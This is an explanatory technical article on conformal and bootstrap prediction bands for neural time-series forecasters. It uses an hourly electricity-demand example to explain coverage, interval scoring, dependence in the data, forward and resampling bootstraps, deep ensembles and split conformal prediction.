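# Conformal and Bootstrap Prediction Bands for Neural Time-Series Forecasters

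## What a calibrated prediction band is

A time-series forecaster is a model trained to predict a series' future values from its history and any other inputs. Neural forecasters usually output a point forecast, which is a single number for each future time. A prediction band puts a range around each of these numbers that is meant to contain the actual value with a stated probability. The band is calibrated if actual values fall inside it that often. Conformal methods set the width of the band from the errors the forecaster made on data outside its training set. Bootstrap methods simulate or resample the series, often retraining the network on each copy, to estimate how far forecasts and outcomes can differ.

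### A demand forecast for the next 24 hours

For example, a neural network might forecast electricity demand. Each morning it receives recent demand and a weather forecast, and it outputs a figure in megawatts (MW) for each of the next 24 hours. The number of steps ahead is the horizon, so the horizons here run from 1 to H = 24. Grid operators use similar methods. NYISO, which runs the New York grid, combines neural networks with regression models to forecast hourly load up to 168 hours ahead. It forecasts each of its eleven zones separately and adds up the results.

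Suppose the network forecasts demand of 18,000 MW for 6 p.m. Demand is a continuous quantity, so the probability that it exactly equals the forecast is zero (Stocker, Małgorzewicz and colleagues, *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting*, 2025). The operator has to buy reserve capacity in advance, so it needs to know how large the error might be. According to *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers* (Yao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the cheapest reserve is enough to cover the largest excess of demand over the forecast with probability 1 − c_R/c_S, where c_R is the cost of a unit of reserve and c_S the cost of a unit of shortfall. When shortfall costs ten times as much as reserve, that probability is 90%. The operator can't work out the reserve from the 18,000 MW forecast alone, because a network that is typically off by 200 MW and one that is typically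 off by 800 MW might both output it. A good point forecast can also miss extremes. In one example from *Probabilistic Low-Voltage Peak Load Forecasting with Time Series Foundation Models* (2026), the point forecast tracked the general course of a local load but missed a morning peak that lay within the forecast's outer quantiles.

### Where forecast error comes from

Wu (2026), in *Prediction Inference of Time Series with Standard ReLU Deep Neural Networks*, divides the error of a neural forecast into two parts. Suppose the next value of the series is

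Y = f(history) + ε,

where f is the true rule, which nobody knows, and ε is noise that nobody could predict from the history. The network has learned an approximation f̂ from limited data, and its forecast error is

Y − f̂(history) = ε + [f(history) − f̂(history)].

The noise ε stays the same size however much training data the operator collects. The term in brackets is the estimation error, which arises because a network trained on a different ten years of demand would have produced a slightly different forecast for tonight. This error should shrink as the training history grows.

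A band that allows only for the noise is too narrow. If the noise and the estimation error are normal and independent, with standard deviations of 300 MW and 150 MW, the total error has a standard deviation of √(300² + 150²), or about 335 MW. A 90% interval computed from the noise alone extends 1.645 × 300 ≈ 493 MW on either side of the forecast and contains the outcome only about 86% of the time. Wu similarly argues that, for real networks, intervals that ignore estimation error reach the right coverage as the sample grows but cover too little while it is small.

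### Intervals, bands and three meanings of coverage

A prediction interval for a single hour is a range meant to contain that hour's demand with probability 1 − α. The miscoverage level α is the share of misses the user accepts, 0.1 for a 90% interval. The 24 intervals side by side make up the prediction band. It is pointwise if each hour on its own has 90% coverage, and simultaneous if the whole 24-hour path stays inside with 90% probability. These are very different demands. A pointwise 90% band misses 2.4 hours a day on average, and if the misses were independent, the whole path would stay inside on only 0.9²⁴, or about 8%, of days. (Errors at neighbouring hours usually move together, which makes clean days commoner than that.)

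"With 90% probability" is still ambiguous, since it leaves open what the probability averages over. Write X for everything the forecaster receives as input and C(X) for the resulting interval. Marginal coverage requires

P{Y ∈ C(X)} ≥ 1 − α,

averaged over all the situations X that might arise. Conditional coverage requires

P{Y ∈ C(X) | X = x} ≥ 1 − α

for practically every individual situation x. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, illustrate the gap with a doctor who gives each patient a range for the effect of a drug. The ranges can be right for 95% of patients overall and for none of the patients under 25, provided that older patients make up the difference. Conditional coverage is plainly what the patient wants. Unfortunately no method can deliver it for every possible distribution of the data with intervals of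 finite length.

In the demand example, the neglected group can be a time of day. Suppose the residuals (observed demand minus forecast) are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 215 MW for twenty hours of the day and 741 MW for the four evening hours. The table compares a fixed-width band with one whose width depends on the hour.

| | Twenty other hours | Four evening hours | Whole day |
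|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed band, half-width | 500 MW | 500 MW | 500 MW |
| Fixed band, coverage | 98% | 50% | 90% |
| Hourly band, half-width | 354 MW | 1,219 MW | 498 MW (mean) |
| Hourly band, coverage | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The fixed band contains the observed value 90% of the time, so it would pass an annual audit, but on an average evening it misses two hours out of four. The hourly band has the same overall coverage and nearly the same mean width, and differs only in how that width is distributed across the hours.

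Real forecasts show the pattern too. *Fourier-Enhanced Recurrent Neural Networks for Electrical Load Time Series Downscaling* (2025) reports miss rates for each hour for nominal 95% intervals around a recurrent network's output. For the Dayton utility, the mean miss rate was 5.1%, close to the intended 5%, but single hours ranged from 1.4% to 12.9%. With only 70 test windows, chance could explain much of that spread, but it could not explain the 24.3% miss rate in the worst hour for the utility AEP, whose intervals were also too narrow on average (mean miss rate 14.4%). *Enhanced Renewable Energy Forecasting using Context-Aware Conformal Prediction* (2025) likewise found that standard methods missed their target substantially in the early morning and the evening.

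Long-run coverage means that the share of outcomes inside their intervals approaches 1 − α as the sequence of forecasts lengthens. It guarantees nothing about any single forecast, so it can hold without any assumption about how the data arise. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) proves this for a method that adjusts its miscoverage level after each hit or miss. Long-run coverage is also easy to achieve with a useless band. For example, a band that is infinitely wide on nine days out of ten and empty on the tenth has a long-run coverage of exactly 90%.

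### Coverage and width together

Coverage therefore means little until one knows the width that bought it. The Winkler score combines the two. For an interval from L to U and an outcome y it equals

- U − L, if y lies inside;
- U − L + (2/α) × (distance from y to the nearer end), if y lies outside.

Lower scores are better. Suppose a 90% interval runs from 17,500 to 18,500 MW. If demand turns out to be 18,200 MW, the score is the width, 1,000. If demand is 18,650 MW, the interval misses by 150 MW, and the score is 1,000 + 20 × 150 = 4,000. The factor 2/α, here 20, makes the best interval on average leave 5% of outcomes beyond each end, as a 90% interval should. Raising the upper end by 1 MW always adds 1 to the score and subtracts 20 whenever demand lies above it, so it lowers the average score only if more than 5% of outcomes lie above. Averaged over the day, the two bands in the table score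 about 1,760 (fixed) and 1,250 (hourly), although their overall coverage and mean width are nearly the same.

Yao and colleagues report coverage, mean width and Winkler score for nominal 90% intervals around forecasts of a computing cluster's power draw over the next 24 hours. LightGBM, a method that fits many small decision trees, produced intervals with a mean width of 5.4 kW, but they contained only 63.4% of outcomes. A temporal convolutional network, a type of neural network, produced intervals about twice as wide, at 10.9 kW, which contained 87.6% of outcomes. The network had the better Winkler score, 18.59 against 25.91 (lower is better). Applying a conformal correction to the network's intervals raised coverage to 87.8% and width to 12.6 kW. The score worsened to 20.17 because the small gain in coverage did not make up for the extra width.

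### Exchangeability, stationarity and mixing

Any method that sets the width from past data requires the future to resemble the past in some respect. The strongest of the usual conditions is exchangeability, which means that reordering the observations leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from one distribution have this property. If 999 past absolute residuals and tonight's are exchangeable, and no two are equal, tonight's is equally likely to have any of the 1,000 ranks, so it has a 10% chance of being among the 100 largest. The guarantee of split conformal prediction, the simplest conformal method, follows from this fact about ranks.

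Stationarity is a weaker condition than exchangeability. It requires the joint distribution to stay the same when the series is shifted in time, but not when it is shuffled. Any run of 24 consecutive residuals then has the same joint distribution as any other. Demand is not stationary because it has daily and yearly cycles. The residuals of a good forecaster come closer, although in the evening example their size still depends on the time of day.

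In a mixing series, the dependence between observations fades as the time between them grows, so events far enough apart are nearly independent, and the probability that both occur approaches the product of their separate probabilities. Wu assumes that the dependence fades at least exponentially fast, which is a common assumption in proofs about time series. This assumption rules out even some series whose correlations fade exponentially. *Conformal Coverage for Time Series* (Zhai, Cheng and Wu, 2026) gives the example of a series in which each value is half the sum of the previous value and a coin flip worth 0 or 1. The correlation between values halves with every step, but doubling today's value and dropping the whole-number part recovers yesterday's value exactly. Repeating the operation recovers any earlier value, so the dependence never fades in the sense that mixing requires. The assumption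 may also fail in practice for electricity data. *Valid and Efficient Split Conformal Regression for Time Series* (Zhai, Cheng and Wu, 2026) examines 264 series of day-ahead load forecast errors from New York and reports signs of long memory in all of them. In a long-memory series, the autocorrelations fade so slowly that their sum is infinite.

Autocorrelation is the most familiar of several ways in which real series break exchangeability. In an exchangeable series, every pair of residuals has the same correlation, whether the two are an hour or a month apart. But if a network's forecast is 400 MW too low at 5 p.m., it will probably be too low at 6 p.m. as well, and there is no similar reason to expect a low forecast at 6 p.m. a month later. Misses then come in runs, and coverage over any one period can be far from 90%. Zhai and colleagues took the published demand forecasts for New England,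 corrected them for calendar effects, and used the 2024 errors to set a 90% band of 549 MW either side. In 2025 the band contained 91.2% of hourly outcomes. Under exchangeability one would expect between 89.1% and 90.9%, and would conclude that the band was too wide. Once they allowed for dependence, the expected range became 84.4% to 93.5%, and 91.2% was unremarkable. A year of hourly data provides much less evidence about calibration than 8,760 independent forecasts would.

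Zhai and colleagues provide a longer record from New York, in a setting much like the running example. They built 90% split conformal intervals with a mean width of 1,017 MW and recalibrated them daily. From 2014 to August 2026, the intervals covered 89.5% of 111,010 hourly outcomes, but yearly coverage ranged from 83.3% in 2016 to 93.4% in 2019.

In volatility clustering, large errors follow large ones, even if their sign is unpredictable, so a band calibrated in a calm period is too narrow in a turbulent one. Gibbs and Candès tracked the coverage of fixed-level 90% intervals for stock-market volatility over moving two-year windows and found that it strayed far from the target, notably for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. They plotted four of the twelve stocks, chosen because the failure was clear, so the plots show that such failures happen, but not how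 often.

A structural break is a lasting change in the series itself. In January 2005 the median error of the New York load forecast shifted by about 2.5 percentage points, or about 440 MW on a load of 17,500 MW. That is nearly enough to push a typical outcome to the edge of the intervals just described. LightGBM's poor coverage on the computing cluster probably has a similar cause, since use of the cluster rose sharply in mid-May, after about 61% of the training period had passed. Unlike autocorrelation and volatility clustering, a structural break cannot occur in a stationary, mixing series. It also cannot be predicted from past residuals.

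### Two ways to set the width

A conformal method leaves the trained network unchanged, collects its errors on a calibration set (observations kept out of training), and makes the band wide enough to have contained the required share of them. Those errors already include both noise and estimation error, so the method needs no model of either, but it does need the next error to resemble the collected ones. A bootstrap method approximates the process that generates the errors. The simple version that *pintervals* (2026) describes is close to the conformal method: it draws repeatedly from the errors on a calibration set and adds them to the point forecast, assuming that the errors are roughly independent and share one distribution. More elaborate versions, such as Wu's forward bootstrap, simulate whole series from the fitted model, retrain the network on each, and record how far the retrained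 network's forecasts fall from the simulated outcomes. They account for estimation error explicitly, but the quality of the band depends on how closely the simulated series resemble the real one.

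## How bootstrap methods simulate forecast error

### Simulating the future from past residuals

The simplest bootstrap for a neural forecaster trains the network once and reuses its residuals as simulated noise. Wu sets it out for an autoregression, a model that forecasts each value of a series from the d values before it, called its lags. After training the network f̂ on n observations, the user computes the residuals and subtracts their mean from each, so that the simulated noise averages zero. A simulated future then starts from the latest observed values and proceeds one step at a time:

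Y*ₙ₊₁ = f̂(Yₙ, Yₙ₋₁, …) + ε*ₙ₊₁

Y*ₙ₊₂ = f̂(Y*ₙ₊₁, Yₙ, …) + ε*ₙ₊₂

and so on up to the longest horizon. Asterisks mark simulated quantities, and each ε* is a random draw, with replacement, from the centred residuals. A few thousand repetitions give a distribution of simulated values at each horizon. For a 90% interval, the user takes its 5% and 95% quantiles.

The mean of the simulated paths also serves as the point forecast. Feeding each point forecast back into the network as if it were the next observation gives biased forecasts when the network is nonlinear. In one of Wu's test series, the next value is log(Y² + 1) plus standard normal noise, where Y is the current value. If Y is 0, the best one-step forecast is log(1) = 0, and feeding it back gives 0 for the second step too. But the value at the first step will almost never be 0, and a deviation in either direction raises the logarithm,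 so the true mean at the second step is about 0.53. Simulated paths carry the noise through the function, so their average approximates the true mean if f̂ is accurate.

The demand network in the running example does not fit this scheme because it outputs all 24 hours at once. *Beyond Point Forecasts* (2026), a survey of probabilistic forecasting, describes a version that would fit, in which the user adds randomly drawn past errors to each horizon's forecast separately.

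A single pool of residuals also gives every hour the same noise, although evening demand in the example is much harder to forecast. The survey describes a 2016 method for solar radiation that addresses this problem by sorting the residuals into bins according to the variables that affect their size, then drawing from the bin that matches the forecast. With one bin for each hour of the day, the operator would get a band close to the hourly one in the earlier table. However, each pool would be smaller, since a year of data leaves only 365 residuals per bin.

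### Why the simple band is too narrow

Residuals from the training data are usually smaller than the errors the network will make on new data. Training fits the network to the observations, including their noise. This shrinks the residuals and causes estimation error, which makes the errors on new data larger.

Both effects are easy to calculate for a linear model. With p coefficients, n observations and noise variance σ², the average variance is σ²(1 − p/n) for the residuals and σ²(1 + p/n) for errors on new outcomes at the same inputs. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 300 MW and there is one coefficient for every five observations. The standard deviation is then 268 MW for the residuals and 329 MW for the new errors. A 90% interval computed from the residuals extends 441 MW on either side of the forecast and contains only 82% of new outcomes.

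The shortfall is worst for inputs unlike the training data, such as the hottest day of the decade. Wu and Politis (2024) recall in *Deep Limit Model-free Prediction in Regression* that, in linear regression with normal noise, the correct interval width contains a factor √(1 + h), where h grows as the new input moves away from the bulk of the training data. An interval made from residual quantiles sets h to zero, so it does not widen for unfamiliar inputs.

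In an extreme case from Wu's experiments, a kernel estimator, which forecasts by averaging the outcomes that followed similar histories, had to learn a rule with ten lags from 50 observations. Two histories of ten values are rarely similar, so the estimator evidently did little more than reproduce each training outcome. Its residuals were close to zero. The intervals had a mean width of 0.08, although a width of about 3.9 was needed to account for the noise alone, and they contained 2.1% of outcomes. A neural network with enough parameters to reproduce its training data would have the same problem.

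Using errors from a calibration set, as *pintervals* does, avoids the shrinkage but leaves less data for training. Wu and Politis (2023), in *Bootstrap Prediction Inference of Non-linear Autoregressive Models*, avoid it without setting data aside by using predictive residuals. They leave out one observation, refit the model to the rest, record the error on the missing observation, and repeat this for every observation. This is practical for a model with a few parameters, but a network trained on ten years of hourly demand would need about 87,600 training runs.

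### The forward bootstrap with refitting

Bootstraps that also simulate the estimation error retrain the network on artificial histories. A forecast starts from the latest observed values, but an artificial history ends at different ones. *Multi-step ahead prediction intervals for non-parametric autoregressions via bootstrap* (Politis and Wu, 2023) traces how statisticians dealt with this mismatch. Thombs and Schucany (1990) simulated linear series backwards from the latest observations, so that every artificial history ended with them. But nonlinear series may have no backward form. Pascual and colleagues (2004) simulated forwards and then fixed the last values at the observed ones. *Bootstrap prediction intervals for linear, nonlinear, and nonparametric autoregressions* (Pan and Politis, 2016) developed this forward bootstrap for one-step-ahead forecasts from nonlinear models and built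 the interval from simulated forecast errors. Politis and Wu extended it to several steps with kernel estimators, and in August 2026 Wu replaced the kernel estimator with a neural network.

Wu's algorithm runs as follows.

1. Train the network f̂ on the real series and centre its residuals.
2. Pick d consecutive observed values at random as a starting point, and simulate a long series from f̂ and randomly drawn residuals. Discard the first 100 values, so that the starting point no longer matters, and keep the next n. They form an artificial history as long as the real one.
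3. Train a new network f̂* on the artificial history, with the same architecture and training settings.
4. Overwrite the last d values of the artificial history with the real ones.
5. Forecast from these values with f̂*, by averaging simulated paths. Call the result Ŷ*.
6. From the same values, simulate one outcome Y* with the original network f̂ and randomly drawn residuals.
7. Record the difference R* = Y* − Ŷ*, called the predictive root.
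8. Repeat steps 2 to 7 many times (1,000 in most of the experiments), and find the α/2 and 1 − α/2 quantiles of the roots. Add them to the real forecast Ŷ to obtain the interval.

In the simulation, f̂ stands in for the true rule f. The real one-step forecast error is ε + [f(history) − f̂(history)], where f is unknown. Its simulated counterpart, the root, is ε* + [f̂(history) − f̂*(history)], where every term is known. If f̂*, the network trained on data simulated from f̂, differs from f̂ by about as much as f̂ differs from f, the roots will have nearly the same distribution as the real errors.

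In the demand example, suppose f̂ forecasts 18,000 MW for tonight and a network retrained on an artificial history forecasts 17,900 MW from the same recent readings. Adding a randomly drawn residual of +250 MW to f̂'s forecast gives a simulated outcome of 18,250 MW. The root is 18,250 − 17,900 = 350 MW, of which 250 MW is noise and 100 MW is estimation error. If the 5% and 95% quantiles of a thousand such roots are −530 and +570 MW, the 90% interval runs from 17,470 to 18,570 MW.

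### How much refitting added in simulations

Wu tested the algorithm on three artificial series, each with 50, 200 or 500 observations. In the first, the next value is log(Y² + 1) plus noise, as above. In the second, it is the sine of the sum of the last five values, plus noise, and the third uses the last ten values instead. The table gives one-step coverage and mean width over 1,000 replications. Wu does not state the nominal level, but widths of about 3.9 for the first series fit a 95% interval for standard normal noise (2 × 1.96 = 3.92).

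| Series | n | Coverage, no refitting | Coverage, refitting | Width, no refitting | Width, refitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log, 1 lag | 50 | 92.7% | 94.1% | 4.11 | 4.28 |
| | 200 | 93.5% | 93.2% | 3.84 | 3.88 |
| | 500 | 95.0% | 95.3% | 3.88 | 3.88 |
| Sine, 5 lags | 50 | 90.7% | 92.0% | 4.42 | 4.63 |
| | 200 | 87.7% | 89.5% | 4.05 | 4.36 |
| | 500 | 88.0% | 91.0% | 3.75 | 4.18 |
| Sine, 10 lags | 50 | 89.7% | 91.8% | 4.34 | 4.60 |
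| | 200 | 84.8% | 86.6% | 3.95 | 4.35 |
| | 500 | 96.1% | 95.5% | 4.63 | 4.65 |

Refitting raised coverage in seven of the nine cases, by at most 3 percentage points. Each coverage figure has a standard error of roughly 1 point, but both methods were tested on the same data, so the differences between them are more precise. The gain tended to shrink at longer horizons. In the five-lag series with 500 observations, coverage five steps ahead was 93.1% with or without refitting, probably because distant forecasts settle near the mean of the series, which is easy to learn.

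In both sine series, coverage fell when the sample grew from 50 to 200, although more data should help. The network's large estimation error may explain the drop. With five lags and 200 observations, the mean squared one-step error was 1.71, of which 1.00 was noise and 0.71 was estimation error. A constant forecast of zero would have had a mean squared error of only about 1.5, because the sine averages zero and its square averages one half. If the errors were roughly normal, a 95% interval around the network's forecasts would have to be 2 × 1.96 × √1.71 ≈ 5.1 wide. The intervals were 4.05 wide without refitting, barely more than the noise alone requires. Refitting widened them to 4.36, less than a third of the increase needed.

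The likely reason is bias. A network that has missed the sine pattern simulates histories without it, so the retrained networks have an easier rule to learn than the original did. The bootstrap measures how much the retrained networks vary around f̂, but not how much f̂ systematically differs from f. Politis and Wu found the same problem with kernel estimators and argue that refitted intervals for several steps ahead need an explicit bias correction. Wu's algorithm has no such correction for networks.

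The good coverage of the ten-lag series at n = 500 is weak evidence that a larger sample solves the problem. To save computing time, Wu trained those networks for 50 passes through the data instead of 100, in batches of 50 observations instead of 10. Each network therefore received about 500 weight updates, the same number as at n = 50, instead of 5,000. The lighter training may explain the result better than the extra data.

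### An earlier test with a well-matched network

Refitting did better in a much older experiment that removed the problem of bias. In *Assessing the Predictions of Dynamic Neural Networks*, Dadhe and Engell (2005) generated data from a network with two hidden neurons, then trained networks of the same form on 200 observations. With only 13 parameters to estimate, the trained networks could come close to the true one. For nominal 95% intervals five steps ahead, with normal noise, using 199 refitted networks raised coverage from 91.1% to 95.6% and mean width by about a tenth. At twenty steps, it raised coverage from 89.9% to 92.0%. Dadhe and Engell acknowledge that their method tacitly assumes that the true process belongs to the class of networks they train.

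Their method has no predictive roots. It simulates the outcomes with the refitted networks and takes the quantiles of those outcomes directly, which matters when training has a consistent bias. Suppose that it tends to produce forecasts 50 MW too low. The original forecast is then 50 MW below the truth, and the refitted forecasts are about 100 MW below it. An interval made from the refitted networks' outcomes centres on the lower figure and so doubles the bias. Wu's roots would average +50 MW and move the interval back up to the truth. (This works only for bias that the simulation reproduces, unlike the missed sine pattern.)

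Dadhe and Engell also deal with two complications that Wu leaves out. One is noise whose size varies over time. They model it with GARCH, in which the current variance depends on recent squared errors and recent variances, and refit this model along with the network. Adding the variance model made little difference. Under GARCH noise, coverage five steps ahead was 91.8% with it and 93.2% with refitting the network alone.

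The other complication is external input. A network that forecasts demand from past demand and weather needs a weather series for every artificial history. Drawing each hour's temperature independently from the records would put January temperatures next to July ones. Dadhe and Engell suggest reusing the recorded inputs, possibly shifted in time, or building new ones from randomly drawn hour-to-hour changes. Reusing the recorded weather is simple, but the estimated error then reflects only networks trained on that particular weather.

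### The test on seven M4 series

Wu also used seven series of 300 to 350 observations from the M4 competition, a public forecasting contest with 100,000 series. Wu replaced each series with its successive differences, trained on a moving window of 50 or 100 observations, and forecast the next five. The table averages the results over the series and the five horizons.

| Window | Lags | Coverage, no refitting | Coverage, refitting | Width, no refitting | Width, refitting |
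|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 90.4% | 91.1% | 250 | 303 |
| 50 | 5 | 83.9% | 86.2% | 178 | 270 |
| 50 | 10 | 76.5% | 80.3% | 254 | 265 |
| 100 | 1 | 88.9% | 89.1% | 211 | 246 |
| 100 | 5 | 77.6% | 82.3% | 208 | 260 |
| 100 | 10 | 51.0% | 62.4% | 184 | 239 |

Refitting raised coverage every time but never to 95%, and with five or ten lags coverage stayed below 90%. Coverage was again lower with more training data. Refitting sometimes widened the intervals a lot for little extra coverage. With five lags and a window of 50, the intervals became about 50% wider and coverage rose by 2.3 points. However, the mean widths are only a rough guide. The standard deviation of the widths is larger than their mean, so one or two volatile series probably dominate the average.

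The experiments compare the network only with a kernel estimator. With ten lags, the refitted kernel estimator covered 18% of outcomes with the shorter window and 39% with the longer one. With five lags and the longer window, it did slightly better than the network, covering 84.7% with narrower intervals. Wu recommends the refitted network because users rarely know the right number of lags, and a bad choice harms the network less. That is a fair conclusion about networks and kernels, but Wu tested no conformal intervals, nor even simple ones from held-out residuals, so the results don't show whether a thousand retrainings achieve more than setting aside part of the sample would.

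### What the theory assumes

Wu proves that the interval without refitting is asymptotically valid, meaning that its coverage approaches the nominal level as the sample grows. The main assumptions are a smooth true rule, independent noise with a fixed distribution, and a stationary series that mixes at least exponentially fast.

The refitted interval is designed to have a stronger property, which Pan and Politis call pertinence. A pertinent interval captures the estimation error as well as the noise. The estimation error shrinks to zero as the sample grows, so simulated and real errors would eventually look alike even if the simulation got their relative size badly wrong. The definition therefore scales both up before comparing them. If A is the real estimation error f(history) − f̂(history) and A* is its simulated counterpart, then aₙA and aₙA* must approach the same distribution for some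 sequence aₙ that grows to infinity. That distribution must not collapse to a single point. The simulation must also reproduce the noise distribution in the limit and keep the noise independent of the estimation error.

Wu assumes that aₙA has such a limiting distribution, because no existing theorem establishes one for deep networks trained on dependent data. Wu does prove that the artificial histories are themselves mixing and that their stationary distribution approaches that of the real series. Wu concludes from this that aₙA* has the same limit as aₙA.

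That last step is open to doubt. The assumption concerns a single fixed process, but the artificial histories come from a different process each time the sample grows and f̂ changes. The bootstrap fails for some estimators even though they have a limiting distribution for every fixed process, because a slight change in the process can change the limit abruptly. Ruling this out for neural networks would take a further argument.

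Wu also restricts the theory to networks with fewer parameters than observations, which excludes many ordinary forecasters. For example, a network that takes a week of hourly demand as input and has two hidden layers of 256 neurons has 109,313 parameters, while ten years of hourly data contain about 87,600 observations. Networks with more parameters than observations often forecast well, but the available error bounds do not cover them. Such networks also tend to reproduce their training data, so the residuals that the bootstrap draws from are close to zero. Refitting does not solve this problem. In the extreme kernel example above, it raised coverage only from 2.1% to 15.0%.

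### Resampling the observations instead

Artificial histories can only be as realistic as the network that generates them. Other bootstraps avoid this dependence by building each new training set from real observations. The pairs bootstrap, which *Uncertainty calibration for latent-variable regression models* (2025) describes for ordinary regression, draws input–output pairs at random with replacement and retrains the model on them. In forecasting, a pair would consist of a stretch of history and the value that followed it. Each pair preserves the real relation between the history and the next value, so if the noise tends to be larger in the evening, the resampled data keep that pattern.

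The same work describes a residual bootstrap, which is intermediate between the pairs and forward methods. It keeps the original inputs and creates new outcomes by adding randomly drawn residuals to the fitted values. Unlike the forward bootstrap, it breaks the link between one step of a time series and the next, because the artificial demand at 5 p.m. doesn't become an input to the forecast for 6 p.m.

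Drawing pairs independently makes the bootstrap understate the estimation error when residuals are autocorrelated. For example, unusually high demand readings from one cold week all pull the trained network in the same direction. Independent draws break up this group of readings, so the retrained networks differ too little. Dadhe and Engell reject independent resampling of a time series for essentially this reason, and resample residuals instead.

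The block bootstrap draws runs of consecutive observations, such as whole weeks, and joins them into a new series. This preserves dependence within each block but breaks it at the joins, so an input window that crosses a join combines unrelated histories. Drawing blocks of consecutive input–output pairs prevents this because each pair keeps its original input window. Longer blocks preserve more of the dependence but leave fewer distinct blocks to draw from, and ten years of data contain only about 520 separate weeks.

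Resampling also leaves some observations out of each training set, and these can serve as test data. EnbPI, a conformal method that uses bootstrap ensembles, depends on these left-out observations. According to tsbootstrap's *Uncertainty quantification guide*, the package's version of EnbPI therefore works with block or independent resampling but does not accept series simulated from a model, which leave no observations out.

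Retraining on resampled data can also make a band too wide. Two networks trained on the same data differ because training starts from random weights and processes the data in random order. *Confidence Intervals and Simultaneous Confidence Bands Based on Deep Learning* (Ben Arie and Gorfine, 2024) shows that the usual bootstrap counts this randomness twice, once in the original network and once in each retrained one. Suppose the earlier example's estimation error of 150 MW consists of 120 MW from the limited data and 90 MW from random training (120² + 90² = 150²). The differences between the retrained forecasts and the original one have a standard deviation of √(120² + 90² + 90²) ≈ 175 MW instead of 150 MW.

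Ben Arie and Gorfine correct this by measuring the differences from the average of 100 networks trained on the original data, in which the training randomness nearly cancels out. In their simulations of survival curves, which give the probability that a patient is still alive at each time, the uncorrected bands covered too often in all five settings, while the corrected bands' coverage was reasonably close to the target. The forward bootstrap should avoid the double counting because its artificial histories come from f̂ itself, so the retrained forecasts scatter around f̂'s forecast.

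### Ensembles that differ only in their random start

The networks in a deep ensemble share one architecture and one training set, and differ only in their initial weights and the order in which they process the data. Even so, *Deep Ensembles* (2019) reports that networks with different random starts reach distinct solutions, and that their predictions differ more than those of variants built around a single trained network.

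Adding bootstrap resampling to such an ensemble usually makes its predictions worse. A bootstrap sample of n observations includes on average a fraction 1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ of the original observations, or about 63% for large n, and neural networks generally benefit from more data. *Why M Heads are Better than One* (2015) compared ensembles of image classifiers that differed in their random starts, their bootstrap samples or both. All of them beat a single network, but resampling made the averaged prediction less accurate than random starts alone. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) found random starts and data shuffling sufficient, and trained every network on the full data. *On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian Deep Ensembles* (2024) notes that an ensemble trained on bootstrap samples can do worse than a single network trained on all the data.

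Much of the case for resampling comes from decision trees, which behave differently from neural networks. *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (2023) examined about 600 ensembles of neural classifiers and found that techniques that increase diversity but weaken the individual networks do harm more often than not. For high-capacity networks, discouraging diversity did no harm and sometimes helped.

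This evidence comes mainly from classification, and much of it concerns the accuracy of the combined prediction. It is a good reason not to average bootstrap networks to obtain the demand forecast, but much weaker evidence against using them to measure error. The forward bootstrap avoids losing 37% of the observations because the point forecast comes from a network trained on all the real data, and each retrained network is trained on a full-length artificial history. Resampling pairs or blocks does lose those observations, so the retrained networks may exaggerate the estimation error of a network trained on all the data.

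In an ensemble with random starts, by contrast, all members learn from the same ten years of demand, so their disagreement reflects the randomness of training and largely misses the error due to limited data. In the example, their forecasts would have a standard deviation of about 90 MW, compared with a full estimation error of 150 MW.

Neither figure includes the noise in demand itself, which brings the total to about 335 MW. The middle 90% of the ensemble's forecasts extends only 148 MW on either side, a range that would contain the actual demand about 34% of the time. Even a perfect bootstrap estimate of the estimation error would widen the range to only 247 MW on either side and raise that share to about 54%. *A Projection-Based ARIMA Framework for Nonlinear Dynamics* (2025), which refits a forecasting model to resampled blocks, therefore treats the spread of the refitted forecasts as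 a confidence interval for the mean of the next value. To get a prediction interval, it adds a randomly drawn residual to each refitted forecast before taking quantiles.

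## How conformal methods turn past errors into a band

### Split conformal prediction step by step

Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and colleagues developed conformal prediction in the late 1990s. Harris Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced the split version in 2002, and it is now the usual choice because it requires training the model only once. The split version works as follows for a single hour of the demand forecast.

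1. Divide the past data into two parts. Train the network f̂ on one part and keep the other, with n observations, as the calibration set.
2. Forecast each calibration observation with the trained network and compute a nonconformity score, a number that says how badly the outcome fits the forecast. The simplest score is the absolute residual.
3. Compute the rank k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.
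4. Find the kth smallest score and call it q̂.
5. Output the interval from f̂ − q̂ to f̂ + q̂.

Suppose the operator kept 19 evenings out of training and the network's absolute residuals at 6 p.m. on those evenings, in MW and in order of size, were

40, 95, 130, 190, 250, 280, 340, 400, 430, 510, 550, 640, 700, 760, 860, 930, 1,080, 1,210, 1,460.

For a 90% interval, k = ⌈0.9 × 20⌉ = 18, and the 18th smallest score is 1,210 MW. If the network forecasts 18,000 MW for tonight, the interval runs from 16,790 to 19,210 MW. The interval would be the same if the largest error had been 5,000 MW instead of 1,460 MW.

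### Why the interval covers

Let S₁, …, Sₙ be the calibration scores and Sₙ₊₁ tonight's score, which the operator will learn only after 6 p.m. The interval contains tonight's demand exactly when Sₙ₊₁ ≤ q̂. We assume for now that no two scores are equal, and rank all n + 1 of them from smallest to largest.

1. If Sₙ₊₁ ≤ q̂, at most k − 1 calibration scores lie below it, so its rank is at most k. If Sₙ₊₁ > q̂, at least k calibration scores lie below it, so its rank is at least k + 1. The interval therefore covers exactly when tonight's rank is k or lower.
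2. If the n + 1 scores are exchangeable, tonight's score is equally likely to have any of the n + 1 ranks.
3. The probability of coverage is therefore k/(n + 1).

Rounding up adds less than 1 to (1 − α)(n + 1), so

1 − α ≤ P{Y ∈ C(X)} < 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

With 19 errors the coverage is 18/20, or exactly 90%. With 20 errors it is 19/21, or 90.5%. Ties can only raise coverage, so the lower bound still holds but the upper bound may fail. If all scores are equal, the interval always covers the true value.

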